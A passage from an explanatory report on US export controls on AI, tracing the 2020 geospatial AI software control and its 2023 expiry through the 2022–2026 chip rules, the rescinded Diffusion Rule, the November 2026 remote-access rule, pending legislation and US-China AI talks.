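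"Rotational pattern" was also unclear. It could mean only that the program recognises an object from different angles. Akin Gump suggested that companies tell BIS if most image-recognition software can do this, in which case the fourth feature would exclude very little. SPIE feared that the rotation terms could also catch some published network designs built to handle rotated images.

Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) explained that the regulations define "specially designed" broadly, so the phrase can sometimes cover software that is merely capable of being used with such a network. Companies would have to examine the facts of each product, including its other intended uses.

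BIS took comments until 6 March 2020 under docket number BIS-2019-0031. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies, argued that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security, and that without changes it would help foreign developers overtake American ones. SPIE said there was evidence that developers in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have software more advanced than the kind BIS had described, which would make the control ineffective.

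BIS extended the rule twice without changing the description of the software or answering these comments. It does not appear to have published any figures on licences for 0D521, so public sources do not show how many companies the rule affected, whether BIS refused any sales to China, or whether the trade group's prediction came true.

### Whether it was an emerging technology control

Many people saw the rule as the first result of Section 1758. Reuters' *U.S. Government Limits Exports of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) called it the first measure Commerce had finalised under its mandate from the 2018 law. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First “Emerging Technology” Control* (Burke, Jalinous and colleagues, 2020) also linked the rule to Section 1758, noting that AI was among the 14 categories in the 2018 notice.

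Akin Gump's lawyers disagreed, arguing that the rule was a temporary control under the 2012 procedure and that BIS was still studying AI separately under Section 1758. They did not know why BIS had chosen the older procedure, but suspected that it wanted a control immediately, while Section 1758 would have required it to publish a proposal and take comments first.

The text of the 2020 rule supports Akin Gump's reading, because it does not mention Section 1758 or call the software an emerging technology. Neither does the first extension, *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). The 2020 rule does cite the Export Control Reform Act as its legal authority, but almost any BIS rule of the time would have done the same.

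The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its description of the control in the second extension, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which has "emerging technology" in its title and calls the 2020 and 2021 rules "consistent with Section 1758". BIS now goes further and lists 0D521 on its website as a unilateral Section 1758 control. Because BIS adopted this label later, a congressional commission's staff could report in June 2021 that the first formal emerging technology controls had been on chemical and biological items. The label is also slightly awkward for BIS, because Section 1758 calls for public comment and the 2020 rule took effect before anyone could comment on it.

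The dispute had little practical effect. Both procedures require the government to seek an international control, and both call for a new decision if no such control is in place after three years. The label did not affect the rules on foreign investment either. Morrison Foerster showed that the software was a "critical technology" for CFIUS regardless, because items that BIS controls for regional stability already had that status. Burke and colleagues had reasoned that it qualified because it was an emerging technology. The label matters mainly for judging how well Commerce carried out Section 1758. Even if the geospatial rule counts, it is only one narrow, temporary control on AI software.

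### China and the American AI Initiative

The rule does not mention China, but Reuters reported it as part of an effort to keep sensitive technology from rival powers such as China. It quoted James Lewis, a technology expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said officials wanted to stop American companies from "helping the Chinese make better AI products" with military uses. AP's *US restricts exports of AI for analyzing satellite images* (2020) also named China as a destination for the restricted exports.

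Lewis's reading is plausible, given how officials were then speaking about China. A worldwide licence requirement fits it, because BIS could approve sales to allies and refuse sales to China case by case. But Lewis worked for a think tank, not the government, and without licensing figures there is no way to check how BIS treated Chinese buyers. Lewis also thought industry would welcome the rule, because companies had feared a much broader crackdown on AI hardware and software.

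The rule does not cite the American AI Initiative or the 2019 order, though it served the order's aim of protecting important AI from competitors.

### The Wassenaar proposal and the expiry

The United States submitted the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement during 2020, as the temporary procedure required. Wassenaar did not formally meet that year because of the pandemic, so BIS extended the control on 6 January 2021, the day it was due to end. BIS said that Wassenaar's limited talks in 2021 had not left enough time to discuss the proposal, and on 6 January 2022 it extended the control again, to 6 January 2023.

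The Bureau of Industry and Security states on its website that the United States "did not obtain consensus" at Wassenaar and that the control expired in January 2023, at the end of its third year. It does not say which members objected or why. The Under Secretary could have kept the control as a US-only measure by publishing a finding that it was still needed, but the regulations show no sign of such a finding.

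The expired entry still appears in the regulations, which can mislead readers. A June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of temporary controls, includes the full description of the software and the end date of 6 January 2023. The government's online version of the regulations, *The Commerce Control List*, had the same entry and date in August 2026, and recorded no amendment to the table after January 2022. The table also still lists the epoxy, whose control ended in November 2016. BIS evidently leaves some lapsed entries in the table, so the end date determines whether a control is still in force. Since January 2023, software that matches the old description has been EAR99, unless another entry on the list covers it.

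## From AI software to AI chips, 2019 to 2026

While the Commerce Department was still looking for a way to describe AI software in an export control, BIS began restricting targets that were easier to identify, starting with individual Chinese buyers. On 9 October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition firm iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

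BIS cited human rights, linking the organisations to mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. American suppliers now needed a licence to send the organisations anything under BIS jurisdiction, even an ordinary EAR99 processor, and BIS would refuse most applications. But SenseTime could still download published American software, and a Chinese competitor that was not on the list could still buy the processor.

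### The argument for hardware

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt. Its interim report of November 2019 recommended using export controls, including joint controls with allies, to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, particularly in chipmaking equipment. The commission also judged that controls on listed items alone could not keep the United States competitive.

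Carrick Flynn set out the reasoning in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 paper for CSET. Flynn compared general AI software libraries to a machine shop in which anyone can make specialised tools. American companies give these libraries away and want the whole world to use them, so they have no reason to help stop the spread. By contrast, chipmaking equipment has few suppliers and is hard to smuggle, as Matheny had already told BIS. Flynn added that a single firm made the lithography machines, and only a few dozen a year.

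Like Matheny, Flynn expected broad controls on AI chips to push China into making its own, but only if China could still buy chipmaking equipment. Flynn therefore wanted equipment controls first. BIS instead restricted chips and equipment together in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands did not tighten their equipment controls until 2023, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile equipment.

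### How the 2022 and 2023 rules work

The 2018 notice had listed AI chipsets without numerical thresholds. The rule that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

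The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip also reached the limit on link speed, so BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell it to China.

Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS also applied the rule to chips that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS restricted equipment for Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, and required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping those factories.

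Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score as the A100 but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. BIS ended this workaround in October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed. The new rule, in force from 17 November 2023, also covered some weaker chips with a high score for their size, since buyers could otherwise combine several small chips to replace a large one. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies anywhere whose parent is headquartered in China.

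Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the threshold at which the rule would have covered a chip of its density.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |

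Numerical limits solved the problem of vague wording, which BIS had failed to solve for software. But they also let manufacturers see exactly how powerful a chip they could still sell.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended chip licensing to the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies faced almost no limits. Most other countries had chip import caps, which could rise if providers met security standards or their governments reached an agreement with Washington. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred.

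The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also introduced the first US export control on model weights. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted weights that developers had published. It could also apply to weights produced abroad with American technology.

Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and a foreign laboratory that obtained them could use the model without paying to train it. But Flynn's objection about free software libraries does not apply to closed weights, because their owners already want to keep them secret.

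Supporters of the rule thought country caps would make it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips through third countries. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, endorsed the approach in April 2025 but asked for changes. The chip industry strongly disagreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the quotas covered a vast array of mainstream products, whatever their use (SIA, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025).

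The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of BIS had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule.

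On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, with government support such as loans. The packages still had to comply with export controls. The order pursued the aim of opening markets, set out in principle 1(e) of the 2019 order.

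### Chip sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of license applications for chips such as the H200, which the bureau had previously been expected to refuse. The H200's performance score is more than three times the 2022 limit.

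Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

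China then became the main obstacle to sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

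### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips outside China. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that no one could ship to China without a licence.

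The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap with two new licence requirements.

The first applies to advanced chips going to any overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies with a parent there. It applies only if the exporter knows about this use, but exporters are expected to check their customers carefully. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later.

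Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among sites that share resources as one system. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that users see. BIS considers them a smaller threat, but the exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

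The second requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption requires monthly reports.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent 1,000 of them to a Beijing firm's subsidiary. The seller needs the data-centre licence, and would need it even if the data centre were in France. If the company rents out only 500, it stays below the threshold for that licence, but the seller still needs the country licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. An American cloud company could put the same chips in Malaysia without the country licence, but would still need the data-centre licence to rent 1,000 of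 them to the subsidiary.

The rule has these dates:

- Both licence requirements and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Some shipments already on their way had a further 30 days.
- The public can comment until 19 January 2027.
- Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that chips they make for certain foreign designers fall outside the controls. It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

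Morrison Foerster confirmed that the formal repeal removed the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. The geospatial software control had already expired in 2023, so BIS had given up two controls written specifically for AI while expanding its controls on the hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, that this was unprecedented in the fellow's experience.

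### Pending legislation

Congress was considering stricter controls in early December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
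- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for adding chip measures to the defence bill. That day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing called *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, a title similar to that of the 2019 protection memorandum. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt argued against adding chip controls to the bill because they would harm the American chip industry. None of the three bills had become law by 5 December.

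### Whether the controls preserved the lead

American developers kept a lead, but its size depends on the measure. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its index combines many tests of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a public website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Votes on ordinary questions can miss differences on hard tasks, so Epoch's index is probably the better guide to the lead that matters to security officials.

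Neither figure shows what the controls achieved, because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the difficulty. Critics treated its strong models of early 2025 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which, like the A800, were legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

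Critics have better evidence on the growth of China's own chip industry, which Flynn had predicted would follow if chip controls came first. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but China's later reluctance to accept the H200 fits the argument. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the chips had arrived too late, since Chinese manufacturers already dominated the market.

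Defenders reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that the equipment controls limit how much China can produce. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions. Defenders therefore argue that selling H200s to China would give its developers the computing power they lack without persuading Beijing to give up its plans. The evidence favours the defenders on short-term computing power, but the critics may prove right about the longer term.

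Smuggling has weakened the controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Huang said in 2025 there was no evidence of diversion, but at the December 2026 hearing he acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Faisal reported.

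American companies' use of Chinese models raises a problem that export controls can't solve. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and American companies download them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. The United States can therefore lose customers to China, including at home, even if it has the most capable models.

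### Talks with China in autumn 2026

The 2019 order treated competitors only as a threat to American technology. By autumn 2026, the United States was also discussing the risks of AI with China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

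The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The effort to keep American chips from Chinese developers continued despite the talks, and the remote access rule took effect the same month.
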